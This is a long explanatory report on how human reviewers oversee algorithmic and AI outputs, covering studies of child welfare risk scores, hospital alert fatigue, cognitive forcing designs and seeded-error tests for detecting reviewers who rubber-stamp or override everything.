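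Staff were well equipped to disagree with the score. They had heard the allegation, could open the county's records, which still had the correct facts, and had learned the job before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) reports that less experienced child welfare workers followed the scores more closely than senior colleagues who had made these decisions without scores. Senior workers may be better at checking a score, or just more attached to their old methods. Neither explanation requires them to distrust the tool more, and we can't tell the two apart from the decisions alone.

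### Fairer decisions, but not clearly more accurate ones

The GroupLens study of the same office, by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, found that staff reduced the racial disparities that the algorithm alone would have produced. The county then told the researchers that its own analysis used different data and exclusions. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculations with the new data. The table gives both sets of results and a separate estimate from Fogliato and colleagues.

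| Analysis | Share investigated if the algorithm decided | Gap | Share that staff investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 71.0% of Black children, 51.0% of white children | 20.0 points | 61.8% and 52.8% | 9.0 points |
| Stapleton and colleagues | 67.9% of Black children, 50.0% of white children | 17.9 points | 50.2% and 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 66% of reports involving a Black child, 51% of other reports | 15 points | 62% and 53% | 9 points |

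In the second row, following the algorithm would have meant investigating many more children than staff did, which could explain some of the difference in the gaps. Fogliato and colleagues held the overall investigation rate constant and still found a smaller gap for staff.

The accuracy results were much less stable. In the original study, the algorithm would have been right about 51.0% of children and staff were right about 46.5%. With the new data, the algorithm scored 48.4% and staff 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues now think neither can be declared more accurate. They also point out that staff were scored on whether a child would enter foster care or be reported again, which they were not trying to predict.

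Staff did not necessarily make the office fairer than it had been, either. Fogliato and colleagues found a 9-point gap both before and after the tool arrived, so staff may only have kept the algorithm from widening it. Rittenhouse and colleagues (2026), however, found that introducing the tool reduced disparities between Black and white children in both investigations and removals from home.

Interviews for the original study help explain why staff departed from the score. Nine of the 13 caseworkers and supervisors said it was too high for families with long histories in public systems, such as welfare, and too low for families with little history. A reviewer whose distrust is this specific knows which outputs to check, unlike one who thinks only that "the computer is always wrong". But the interviews took place in 2021, several years after the decisions in the data, so they can't establish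 that the same doubts drove those decisions.

*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides stronger evidence that child welfare workers can use a risk score well without obeying it. The randomised trial covered 4,681 reports in another American county. Teams of about five workers could consult the score for some families but not for others. They could choose whether to look at it and remained free to decide as they liked. They looked at it in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

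Children whose reports came with a score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families overall and no more of those with high scores. The teams' notes suggest that the score, which summarised a family's past, let them think about what had recently changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the score alone would have, unlike most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city.

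Every team was free to ignore the score and discussed each case together, so the trial can't show whether either of these contributed to the result, or what would have happened under a mandate. The researchers randomised access to the score, not how much workers trusted it or whether they resented it.

### Willing users also accept bad advice

Willing users of AI can also fail as reviewers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients. They could choose to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. One group received sound advice, while the other received some advice with serious errors planted by the researchers.

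The doctors given faulty advice scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, according to the medical newsletter AI-Rx. Only three of the six cases were affected, so if the errors account for the whole difference, scores on those cases were about 23 points lower.

The doctors in the Pakistani trial were free to reject the advice and had training that should have helped them do so. Training may not be much protection in general. *The harsh verdict gets a pass* cites a preprint by Puppart and Aru in which a short course in AI literacy didn't reduce over-reliance. The trial showed that wrong advice harmed these doctors' diagnoses. But it compared good advice with bad and had no group that the researchers had made more sceptical, so it doesn't show whether distrust would have protected them.

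Stated distrust doesn't guarantee closer checking either. In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Dolan (2026) describes the Greek teachers tested by Goulas and colleagues as professing to distrust AI. Yet these teachers corrected unfairly low marks less fully when the marks were labelled as coming from an AI rather than a colleague. When marks were too generous, the label made no significant difference, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*.

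This need not contradict Beck and colleagues' finding about sceptics, because the two experiments made different comparisons. Goulas and colleagues compared marks from an AI with marks from a person, while Beck and colleagues compared people who liked AI with people who didn't. Sceptical teachers could have corrected the AI more than enthusiastic teachers did, but less than they would have corrected a colleague.

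### What an experiment would need

To show that distrust or resentment itself makes reviewers worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, an experiment would need:

- Randomly assigned distrust. The researchers could show some reviewers genuine examples of the system's failures and others genuine examples of its successes.
- Separately assigned imposition and job threat. Half the reviewers could choose their tool, while each of the others had to use one that somebody else had chosen. In a workplace where it was true, the researchers could tell some reviewers that their corrections would train a replacement.
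- Questions about distrust and resentment after these steps, to confirm that each had changed the attitude it was meant to change.
- The same outputs, workload, penalties and means of checking for everyone, with enough right and wrong outputs to measure both the catch rate and the false-override rate.
- People who review such outputs for a living, and enough time for habits to form.

The researchers should also make checking quick for some reviewers and slow for others. If distrust does harm by discouraging checking, it should narrow the gap between the two rates mainly when checking is slow. If it makes people careless or vindictive, the gap should narrow even when checking is quick. Calculating *d′* would also show whether distrustful reviewers had become worse at spotting errors or had only changed how readily they overrode the AI.

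There appears to be no published experiment like this. Manzey and colleagues came close by varying how reliable the alarms were in a simulated chemical plant and telling the students how reliable they were. But they didn't force an unwanted tool on anyone or threaten anyone's job. Beck and colleagues varied early errors but didn't check whether opinions changed. Goulas and colleagues varied who had supposedly given a mark and whether it was too harsh or too generous, but not how much the teachers trusted AI. The evidence on resentment comes almost entirely from interviews, in which people explain their own behaviour.

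### Which links have evidence behind them

| Proposed link | Main evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| People who know that most alarms are false often ignore nearly all of them when they can't check | Manzey and colleagues | Shown, among students in a simulation |
| People reject fewer outputs when rejecting takes more work | Beck and colleagues | Shown, among paid volunteers |
| Wrong advice leads willing professionals into error | The trial of doctors in Pakistan | Shown, with fictitious patients |
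| Sceptical people catch more errors | Beck and colleagues | Correlation |
| Clinicians accept fewer reminders when they get more of them, and more repeats | Ancker and colleagues | Correlation |
| Staff who can consult the original records resist wrong scores | De-Arteaga and colleagues | Plausible, but nobody varied their access |
| Distrust makes reviewers less able to tell right outputs from wrong ones | No direct test | Conjecture |
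| Resentment or fear of replacement leads to blanket override or rubber-stamping | Interviews | Conjecture |

Distrust probably contributes to blanket override, since the students who ignored their alarms did so because they knew how often the alarms were false. But this behaviour nearly disappeared among other students who had equally bad alarms but could check them in eight seconds. The evidence that poor tools and badly designed jobs are to blame is therefore stronger than the evidence against distrustful people. An employer who replaced its sceptical reviewers with enthusiastic ones would be acting on a conjecture, and if Beck and colleagues' correlation holds in its workplace, the new reviewers would miss more of the system's errors.

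## Which changes to the review task keep a distrustful reviewer informative?

An employer can change the review task more easily than it can change what reviewers think of the system. Some changes to the task aim to earn trust or reduce resentment. Others could keep a reviewer's decisions informative even if her opinion of the system never improves.

| Change to the task | Does it work by raising trust? | Who took part in tests |
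|---|---|---|
| Fewer, more precise alerts | Yes, by making alerts worth trusting | Hospital staff |
| Severity levels, and alerts sent to the right person | Partly; a colleague's advice can replace trust in the software | Hospital staff |
| Judging before seeing the output, and other forced pauses | No | Crowdworkers; doctors for forced responses |
| Evidence that is quick to check | No | Students; content moderators |
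| Equal effort for approving and overriding, with short reasons | No | Paid volunteers; doctors for written reasons |
| Deciding in advance where the AI may act | No | Crowdworkers |
| Better work design and a say in the system | Yes, and by reducing resentment | Small workshops that didn't measure error detection |

Most of the tests on clinicians counted how often the clinicians acted on an output, which doesn't show whether they were right to. None of the tests chose participants for their hostility, so we mostly have to infer how a hostile reviewer would respond to each design.

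### Fewer and more precise alerts

Alert software flags an order when the evidence of a hazard passes a threshold. If a hospital raises the threshold, its staff see fewer alerts and more of them are correct, but the software misses more hazards. The share of alerts that are correct also depends on the *base rate*, the share of orders that are hazardous:

positive predictive value = base rate × share of hazards flagged ÷ [base rate × share of hazards flagged + (1 − base rate) × share of safe orders flagged]

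Suppose that 2% of orders are hazardous and that the software has a *d′* of 2, so it separates hazardous orders from safe ones about as well as reviewer C separated wrong answers from right ones. Among 10,000 orders, four possible thresholds would give these results:

| Hazards flagged (of 200) | Safe orders flagged (of 9,800) | Total alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 3,540 | 3,730 | 5% |
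| 160 | 1,209 | 1,369 | 12% |
| 120 | 395 | 515 | 23% |
| 80 | 119 | 199 | 40% |

The results at the lowest threshold are close to what some hospitals experience. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, 105 of 1,799 alerts (5.8%) were both appropriate in content and relevant to the patient. Even at the highest threshold in the table, most alerts are false, and the software misses 120 of the 200 hazards.

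Giving the software better information would help more than raising its alert threshold. With a *d′* of 3, it could flag 160 hazards and only about 151 safe orders, so about half of its alerts would be correct. The Leuven hospital could have achieved some of this improvement by having the software check whether patients were taking two interacting drugs at the same time.

Greater precision may not change a reviewer's behaviour. In the decision model, the doctor would dismiss every alert even if 40% were correct. The pharmacist, who can check faster but gives up when more than 75% are wrong, would ignore the alerts at the three lower thresholds and check them all at the highest.

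*Optimizing Best Practice Advisory alerts in electronic medical records* (Ng, Kansal and colleagues, 2023) describes a programme to cut pop-up alerts at two hospitals and their clinics in Singapore. From early 2019, a committee of clinicians, pharmacists and computing staff looked at how often each alert appeared and how often people overrode it. Anyone who wanted a new alert had to find a clinician to take responsibility for it.

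The committee changed or removed seven alerts. Four were allergy alerts that had appeared even when someone opened the ordering page just to read it. The committee limited these to people entering drug orders and stopped sending them to nurses, who had no authority to verify allergies in the system. Nurses' pop-ups from the seven alerts fell from about 69,000 a month to 183.

Between 2018 and 2021, pop-ups fell by 59.6%, from about 297,000 to 120,000 a month, although the number of different alerts rose from 54 to 360. Staff acted on 54.7% of pop-ups in 2021, compared with a reported 8% in 2018. The 2018 figure is probably too low, because Ng and colleagues also report that staff acted on 32.6% of pop-ups from the seven alerts that year. Those alerts produced about 241,000 pop-ups a month, so staff would have acted on at least 26% of all pop-ups even if they had ignored every other alert.

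The improvement still looks large, but the researchers had no comparison hospital and didn't check whether the actions were right or whether staff completed them. They found no serious harm linked to the changes, but catheter infections in intensive care rose from 3.39 to 4.26 per 1,000 catheter-days after the committee removed a reminder about catheters. The rise could easily be due to chance, but the numbers are too uncertain to rule out harm.

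Hostile reviewers could undermine a programme like this without meaning to. A doctor who dismisses alerts by their colour won't discover that the remaining ones are better. And because the committee used override rates to choose which alerts to target, staff who override everything could cause a hospital to remove correct alerts.

### Severity levels and the right recipient

A hospital can also vary how forcefully its alerts interrupt people. At an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai, software checks prescriptions and assigns each problem one of three alert levels. A reminder only informs the doctor. A warning requires her to revise the prescription or write down why she won't, and a mandatory alert requires her to revise it.

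Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, examined 123,914 prescriptions that the software flagged in 2024. Doctors went ahead with 99% of the prescriptions that set off a reminder, 46% of those that set off a warning and 3% of those that set off a mandatory alert. This shows that doctors respond to force, but not that they judged the more forceful alerts more accurately, because the hospital used different levels for different problems and Tang and colleagues had no independent assessment of which alerts were right.

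An older comparison has a similar weakness. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* cites work by Paterno and colleagues in which clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe drug-interaction warnings where the hospital ranked its warnings by severity, and 34% where it didn't. But a hospital would also record 100% acceptance if its software blocked those orders.

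*Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviewed 39 studies and found no sign that severity levels made doctors accept advice more often. It counted advice as accepted only if the doctor changed the prescription. In the 22 studies that looked for such changes in patients' records, doctors accepted 38.67% of advice from pop-ups that interrupted them and 61.57% of advice that reached them in other ways.

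The only alternative that appeared to help was sending alerts to pharmacists, who could then advise the doctor. Hussain and colleagues suggest that pharmacists filter out irrelevant alerts and are more polite than a pop-up, and that doctors are used to consulting them. The evidence is limited to four of the 22 studies, and those four covered areas such as antibiotics and kidney dosing, where doctors may be more willing to take advice.

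*Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System* reports that a pharmacy team filtered out most of the alerts it examined, giving doctors advice about 1,070 of 3,612 technically valid alerts. Doctors accepted 71% of the advice that came from critical alerts and 58% of the rest.

A doctor who distrusts the software may still listen to a colleague, so her opinion of the software matters less. But the pharmacist is now the main reviewer of the alerts, and if she resents the extra work, she can discard good alerts before any doctor sees them. Mandatory alerts prevent this neglect but can do serious harm when they are wrong. Hussain and colleagues note that alerts with a "hard stop", which are very difficult to override, have kept some patients from getting potentially life-saving treatment in time.

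### Judging first, and other forced pauses

*Cognitive forcing* means interrupting a quick decision so that the person has to think about it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this with 199 crowdworkers. The participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI made suggestions but chose the wrong ingredient to replace in a quarter of the questions.

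The ordinary designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The forcing designs made people decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Ordinary explanation | Forced pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
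| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced pauses helped people resist wrong suggestions but didn't make them more accurate overall than ordinary explanations did, so they must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that people rejected about 28% of right suggestions with ordinary explanations and 33% with forced pauses. Their catch rate for wrong suggestions rose from 36% to 52%. The gap between the two rates grew from roughly 8 points to 19, so people's decisions became more informative even though their overall accuracy hardly changed.

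The more people liked a design or trusted the AI's suggestions, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between how well a design works and how well people accept it. People's dislike of the forcing designs was fairly mild, though. They rated these designs as more complex, but on average did not trust or prefer them significantly less than ordinary explanations.

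The benefit also depended on motivation. Among people who enjoy mental effort, the share who got the whole answer right when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to about 6%, which could be chance. A reviewer who resents a system she never asked for may not want to think harder.

When trust is low, it helps to have reviewers judge before they see the AI's output, because their opinions then can't be reactions to it. A hospital can compare a doctor's opinion with the AI's output and send disagreements to a colleague. But the doctor has to do the whole task herself, so the AI saves her little time, and a hostile doctor could enter any answer to reach the next screen.

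Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people may resist unsolicited advice when it contradicts their first idea. Giving reviewers a button to ask for advice avoids this problem, but a reviewer who distrusts the AI may never press it, in which case her decisions would be no better than her unaided judgement. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a more recent paper on AI-assisted writing, cautions that too much disruption can increase mental load, worsen performance and reduce trust.

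Eight UCLA Health clinics tried a cruder kind of forcing with an alert that recommended certain blood pressure drugs for patients with diabetes. According to *Impact of a "Chart Closure" Hard Stop Alert on Prescribing*, doctors responded to 6 of 105 alerts when they were free to ignore them, and to 122 of 179 once they had to respond before closing the patient's record. But dismissing an alert with a reason counted as a response, so a doctor who dismissed every alert this way would have had a 100% response rate.

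### Evidence that is quick to check

Students in the simulated chemical plant almost stopped ignoring bad alarms once they could check them in eight seconds. Snapchat's moderators made more use of explanations that pointed to particular words in a post. But explanations don't always make checking easier.

In the meal experiment, the explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. Whenever the AI was wrong, the list omitted the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. People could have found the error by comparing the list with the picture, but only 8% chose the right ingredient, far fewer than when they had no AI. The explanation also gave figures for carbohydrates and flavour, which supported the AI's suggestion without revealing what the AI had overlooked.

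Distrustful reviewers need evidence that doesn't depend on the AI's reasoning, such as a laboratory result or the relevant line of a package insert. They can then check an output without having to trust the AI.

One prescribing error at the Shanghai hospital was easy to confirm. The ordering software filled in a default dose of two sprays per nostril for a steroid nasal spray, which is the adult dose. Children aged 3 to 11 should have one. The checking software missed the error because it read the "2" as the total for both nostrils. After pharmacists corrected the rule in April 2024, flagged prescriptions for the spray rose from between two and four a month to 3,022 in May. Over the year, doctors did not go ahead with 85% of the flagged prescriptions.

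A doctor can confirm this error by looking at the child's age and the dose, which may be why so many revised the dose. But most dosage alerts at the hospital also required either a revision or a written reason, so doctors may have revised the dose because it was easier than writing a reason.

Quick checks do little to counter hostility. In the decision model, the pharmacist who enjoyed overriding the system dismissed everything even though checking was easy. A hostile reviewer might search the evidence for a small flaw to justify an override. That is still better than dismissing the output unread, because a colleague can look at the same evidence and disagree.

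### Equal effort, and reasons that mean something

People in Beck and colleagues' experiment rejected fewer claims when they had to type in corrections. An employer can make approving and overriding equally easy, but that may not be enough to make anyone check.

The caseworker in the decision model approved everything because the paperwork for each override added 5 to her burden. Without the paperwork, approving or overriding without checking would each carry a burden of 1, and checking would still carry 1.5. If the paperwork stayed but the effort of checking fell to 0.5, she would still approve everything, because finding an error would mean filing a report. Checking would become her least burdensome choice, at 0.5, only if her employer both abolished the paperwork and reduced the effort of checking.

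Doctors can usually dismiss an alert with a click but need several steps to act on it. Some hospitals add a button that makes the correction immediately, for example by lowering the dose. Hussain and colleagues saw no clear sign that such shortcuts led doctors to accept more alerts.

Making overrides easier also helps reviewers who want to override everything. An employer could instead ask for a reason after a random sample of decisions, including approvals. If it asked about one decision in 20 and each answer took 20 seconds, reviewers would spend an average of one second per decision on reasons, and they couldn't avoid the questions by always approving or always overriding.

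The reasons doctors give for overriding alerts may still be worthless. Hussain and colleagues cite a study of doctors who said they overrode alerts because they intended to monitor the patient. Slight and colleagues, who ran the study, found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of cases. When a doctor selects this reason, the hospital's software could open an order for the necessary test, which would make the reason more meaningful.

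Someone also has to read the reasons. Doctors in Shanghai gave reasons for keeping 25,844 flagged prescriptions, and 97% of those prescriptions went ahead. Pharmacists were supposed to review these reasons whenever they were online, but a prescription went through automatically if they didn't respond within 30 seconds. They reached a decision on only 1,089 prescriptions and disapproved of 220, about one in five. Doctors accepted the pharmacist's view in 160 of those cases and rejected it in 60. These prescriptions may not have been typical, but pharmacists who disagreed could sometimes change the outcome.

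A short list of reasons should separate "the alert is wrong about this patient" from "the alert is right, but I accept the risk". Only the first is a claim that the software made an error. An option such as "I had no time to check" would give a busy reviewer an honest alternative to typing nonsense, if her employer didn't punish her for using it. A resentful reviewer could still pick the top item every time, so an employer should verify a sample of the reasons before using them to retrain the system.

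### Deciding in advance where the AI may act

Some reviewers trust a system with certain cases but not others. People can specify beforehand where a model may act and handle the remaining cases another way, an approach Lai and colleagues call *conditional delegation*. They tested it with rules for online comments. Each rule named a word, and the system reported comments that contained the word and that the model judged toxic.

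The researchers recruited 240 crowdworkers and asked each to write at least ten rules. Participants could search for comments containing a word, and most could also see the model's verdicts. Half worked with Wikipedia comments like those the model was trained on, and half with Reddit comments, a kind it was not trained on. A comparison group wrote simpler rules that reported every comment containing a chosen word, as some Reddit moderators already do.

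The rules increased the model's *precision*, the share of reported comments that really were toxic, on both Wikipedia and Reddit. On Wikipedia, the rules and model together were also more precise than the simpler word rules. On Reddit they weren't, because the model made too many mistakes. Even among the Reddit comments it reported with the most confidence, only 58% were toxic.

One of the most useful rules on Wikipedia was the word "you". The model was good at recognising when someone used it in a personal attack, though reporting every comment that contains it would be absurd. Explanations of the model's verdicts helped people write rules faster but didn't improve the rules. On Reddit, people who saw a list of the words the model relied on most wrote less precise sets of rules than people who saw only its verdicts.

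This approach suits a reviewer who distrusts the model on particular kinds of cases. She can write rules that exclude the kinds where she has seen it fail, and her employer can test the rules on old cases before using them. Lai and colleagues tried a version of their model without such rules on a Reddit forum, and the moderators asked them to shut it down because it flagged too many harmless comments. Rules might have let the moderators keep using the model for the comments it judged well.

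A hostile reviewer could write rules so narrow that the model almost never acted. Those rules might even have perfect precision, so an employer would also need to measure *coverage*, the number of cases the rules include. Lai and colleagues encouraged both precision and coverage by paying a bonus for toxic comments reported and deducting money for harmless ones. They did not count toxic comments that fell outside the rules, but a hospital or court would need someone to review every case the model didn't handle. They didn't test experienced moderators, but expect them to write better rules than crowdworkers.

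### A better job and a say in the system

Better outputs or controls may do little for a reviewer who resents what the system has done to her job. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) studied what people want from oversight work by holding workshops with four groups of three people with backgrounds in computer science or psychology. The participants oversaw an AI that had graded student tests, then designed on paper an interface that would have helped them.

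The reviewers had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for points that the AI had wrongly awarded, or making sure that borderline cases were graded fairly. They also liked concentrating on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which would be a poor way to find errors unless the AI's errors happened to be in those tests.

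Participants in the study by Faas and colleagues wanted clear responsibilities, some insight into how the AI reached its decisions, a meaningful contribution to the work, and contact with the AI and other reviewers. Faas and colleagues combined these preferences with research on job satisfaction to produce twelve design considerations, meant to support the reviewer's wish to do the job properly, which Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions. But they didn't test whether the new interfaces would help anyone catch more errors, and two two-hour sessions can't show how people would feel after a year.

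Employers can also give reviewers a say in how the system behaves, though they often ask late or leave out the people most affected. *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users* (Baysari, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a Sydney hospital that switched on every available type of medication alert and involved its users in a redesign four years later. Junior doctors enter most prescriptions, but the committee in Singapore had none because they changed posts too often to take part easily.

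A hospital can consult its doctors about alerts without removing every alert they dislike. In a survey reported in *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, the alert that doctors ranked most problematic was a notice that a deadline had passed and pharmacists would no longer check the prescription. The hospital kept that alert and removed the next two on the list, a notice that a drug was "powerful" and a warning that prescribing too many drugs would reduce the hospital's payment. It chose those two because removing them posed little risk to patients. Doctors who aren't told this reason may decide that the survey was a formality and resent the remaining alerts even more.

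## How can an organisation detect empty oversight and correct it?

A hospital can cut its false alerts and make the rest easy to check, but its logs still won't show whether doctors judge each alert on its merits. The Spanish police have a similar problem with VioGén, an algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The EDPS reports that an external audit found officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. To find out whether the officers were still checking the recommendations, someone would have to compare their decisions with answers from another source.

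### Planting errors in the queue

A *seeded error* is a case with a known wrong output that someone places in the review queue to test whether reviewers catch the error. Airports use a version of this called *threat image projection*. Software inserts realistic but fictional threats into baggage X-rays at unpredictable intervals. It immediately shows the screener whether she found each threat.

The EDPS suggests similar tests for people who oversee automated decisions, because vigilance declines when failures are rare. It credits threat image projection with keeping screeners attentive and helping them learn, but gives no detection rates. The airport example therefore shows that an employer can run such tests during ordinary work, but not how much they improve that work.

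A screener who sent every bag for a search would find every projected threat, so the test also has to include outputs that experts have confirmed are right.

The best errors to plant when testing reviewers are ones the system has made before, because errors made up for the test may be too easy to catch. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study caught far more fabricated figures than errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules to spot, so a tester could raise or lower the catch rate just by changing the mix of errors.

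Seeded errors also have to be harmless. If a doctor approves a seeded prescription, the software must stop it before it reaches the pharmacy. Seeded errors should be fairly rare too, because frequent errors give reviewers good reason to check more often, and the test then measures behaviour that it caused. For example, if a system is wrong 2% of the time and an employer adds 100 seeded errors to 1,000 ordinary outputs, about 11% of the outputs are now wrong. A distrustful reviewer may also trust the system even less, unless someone tells her soon after each decision which errors were seeded.

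### Two reviewers, one test

Suppose that over several months an employer adds 20 seeded errors and 200 outputs known to be correct to the queues of two reviewers, E and F.

| | E | F |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors overridden | 14 of 20 (70%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Known-right outputs overridden | 10 of 200 (5%) | 176 of 200 (88%) |
| Difference between the two rates | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| 95% interval for the difference | 0.45 to 0.85 | −0.12 to 0.16 |

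F overrides nearly everything, and her decisions barely depend on whether the output is right. An employer who counted only the seeded errors each reviewer caught would mistake her for the better reviewer.

The interval shows how far chance could have affected the result. A simple approximation is

difference ± 1.96 × √[catch rate × (1 − catch rate) ÷ 20 + false-override rate × (1 − false-override rate) ÷ 200]

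For E, the term after the ± sign is 0.20. The approximation is rough with only 20 seeded errors, but Newcombe's method, which works better with small samples, leads to the same conclusion. Its intervals are 0.43 to 0.81 for E and −0.18 to 0.11 for F.

F's interval includes zero, so the test provides no good evidence that her decisions are informative. They could still be slightly informative, since the true difference could be a little above zero. But if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, F's rates imply 802 errors in every 1,000 outputs and E's imply 75, compared with 100 if nobody reviewed them.

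The same test would expose a rubber-stamper. If a reviewer overrode 1 of the 20 seeded errors and 2 of the 200 correct outputs, the two override rates would differ by 0.04, with an interval that also includes zero.

Nearly all the uncertainty in E comes from the small number of seeded errors. Seeding 80 errors would halve E's margin of error to about 0.10 if the rates stayed the same. Using 800 known-right outputs instead of 200 would hardly change it.

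A small test can also fail to recognise a useful reviewer. Someone who catches 35% of errors and overrides 5% of correct outputs would get an interval that includes zero about 15% of the time. A hospital that tested 40 such reviewers once each would probably suspect about six of them wrongly. It could pool the results to judge the team, but an average over ten reviewers like E and one like F would hide F. The hospital should retest any reviewer whose interval includes zero before deciding anything about them.

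### Second opinions, hidden outputs and response times

An organisation that can't plant errors safely, or doesn't have enough confirmed errors, can ask a second person to judge a random sample of cases. The EDPS describes two versions of this "four-eyes principle". The second reviewer may confirm or challenge the first one's decision, or both may decide without knowing what the other decided. Separate decisions are better for testing oversight because the second reviewer has no decision to defer to. She should not see the AI's output either, since it could sway her as it swayed her colleague.

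Second reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose the AI is wrong 10% of the time and the second reviewer judges about 90% of cases correctly, with mistakes unrelated to E's. Half of the outputs the second reviewer considers wrong would be right. Measured against those judgments, E would seem to override 37.5% of wrong outputs and 5.8% of right ones, a gap of 32 points instead of the true 65. F's measured gap would stay close to zero, so the employer could still tell E and F apart, but it would underestimate E.

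The sample must include approvals as well as overrides. The EDPS also recommends checking more of the high-risk cases and covering different groups of people, in case the system performs worse for some of them. An employer who samples some kinds of case more heavily must weight the results to estimate what happens across the whole queue. Sampling after the fact can come too late for people already harmed by a wrong decision.

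Appeals offer some extra evidence, but they mostly reveal errors that hurt the person affected, because someone who wrongly received a benefit, for example, has no reason to appeal.

An organisation can find out how the AI's output affects a reviewer by withholding it in a random share of cases. Suppose a caseworker's decision differs from the system's answer in 25% of the cases where she can't see that answer. If she disagrees with it in only 2% of the cases where she can see it, seeing the answer is making her more likely to agree. If she disagrees in 90%, she is reacting against it, because she would have reached the same answer on her own in most of those cases. If she still disagrees in 25%, that suggests she ignores it, although it could also be pushing her towards agreement in some cases and away from it in others.

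A hospital could do the same with alerts by recording some without showing them, then comparing how often doctors change their orders with and without the alert. It shouldn't hide a warning about a serious hazard unless a pharmacist can still see it. The hospital would also need to know which alerts were right, since an alert that leads doctors to change many orders may be making those orders worse.

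Response times are easy to collect but can mislead. A doctor who closes a 60-word alert in half a second hasn't read it, but she may have recognised it and dismissed it correctly. Another who takes two minutes may be thinking hard or answering the phone. A stronger sign of empty oversight is a reviewer who spends no longer on difficult cases than on easy ones. Even so, a fast or uniform pace is a reason to test a reviewer's decisions, not proof that they are bad. Setting a minimum review time doesn't ensure scrutiny, because a reviewer can simply wait before clicking.

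### Secret tests and resentment

The judges in Christin's study ignored risk scores partly because they saw the scores as a way to monitor them. Staff like these could easily see secretly planted errors as a trap and resent the system more. This is an inference from how people react to monitoring, not an established effect of planted errors. Secrecy also creates a practical problem, because reviewers who learn about the tests may assume that any strange output was planted by management and stop reporting real faults.

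An employer can announce the programme without revealing which cases are tests. It can tell reviewers roughly how many tests to expect, who will see the results and what will happen afterwards. Reviewers could also help choose the errors, which would make the tests harder to dismiss as unrealistic.

Reviewers may check more carefully once they know about the tests, so the results could make past oversight look better than it was. This extra care is a benefit if the tests continue indefinitely. To learn how reviewers behaved before the tests were announced, an employer can ask experts to judge a sample of old decisions.

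Punishing reviewers for bad results is risky even when the results are accurate, because reviewers can protect themselves without getting better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. For example, they can override more often if they lose pay for missing seeded errors, or approve more often if they lose pay for needless overrides.

The EDPS also warns against making operators scapegoats for system-wide failures. When someone misses a critical alert, it says investigators should ask why the organisation gave her more alerts than she could manage. But an employer must still be able to remove someone who deliberately sabotages the system, or who still can't do the job after getting better tools and being tested again. Moving her to other work without cutting her pay would protect the public and give her colleagues less reason to fear the tests.

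### Matching the remedy to the result

The tests can help an employer decide what to change first.

| Result | Likely problem | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the outputs that reviewers see are wrong | The system | Fix, restrict or withdraw it |
| Reviewers catch far more errors when they have more time | Workload | Fewer cases or quicker checks |
| Reviewers decide correctly when the output is hidden, but approve wrong outputs when they can see them | Penalties for disagreeing, or automation bias | Remove the penalties, or have people decide first |
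| Some reviewers do consistently better than others on the same test | Differences in skill or attitude | Vary how much discretion each one has |
| Reviewers report real errors, but the system keeps making them | Nobody acts on the reports | Make someone responsible for answering them |

An employer should check the system's accuracy before judging the reviewers. If most outputs are wrong, a high override rate may be the employer's best evidence that something needs fixing. An employer that can't fix the system can limit it to the cases it handles well, or withdraw it, as UC Davis Health did with the BioButton.

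Changes to workload and penalties may matter more than training. The EDPS describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019 and compared welfare claimants' reported income with tax records. Staff were supposed to check the automated debt notices, but many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy. Training on automation bias would not have changed those targets. An employer who suspects a similar problem can give half of its reviewers fewer cases for a month and then compare the two groups' results on the same test.

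Where reviewers differ in skill, the employer can give them different powers. E could override outputs on her own authority. Having a colleague confirm F's overrides would take too much of the colleague's time, because at her current rates F would override 882 of every 1,000 outputs. F may be good at the underlying job, so it would be more practical to give her cases without the AI while her manager finds out what has gone wrong.

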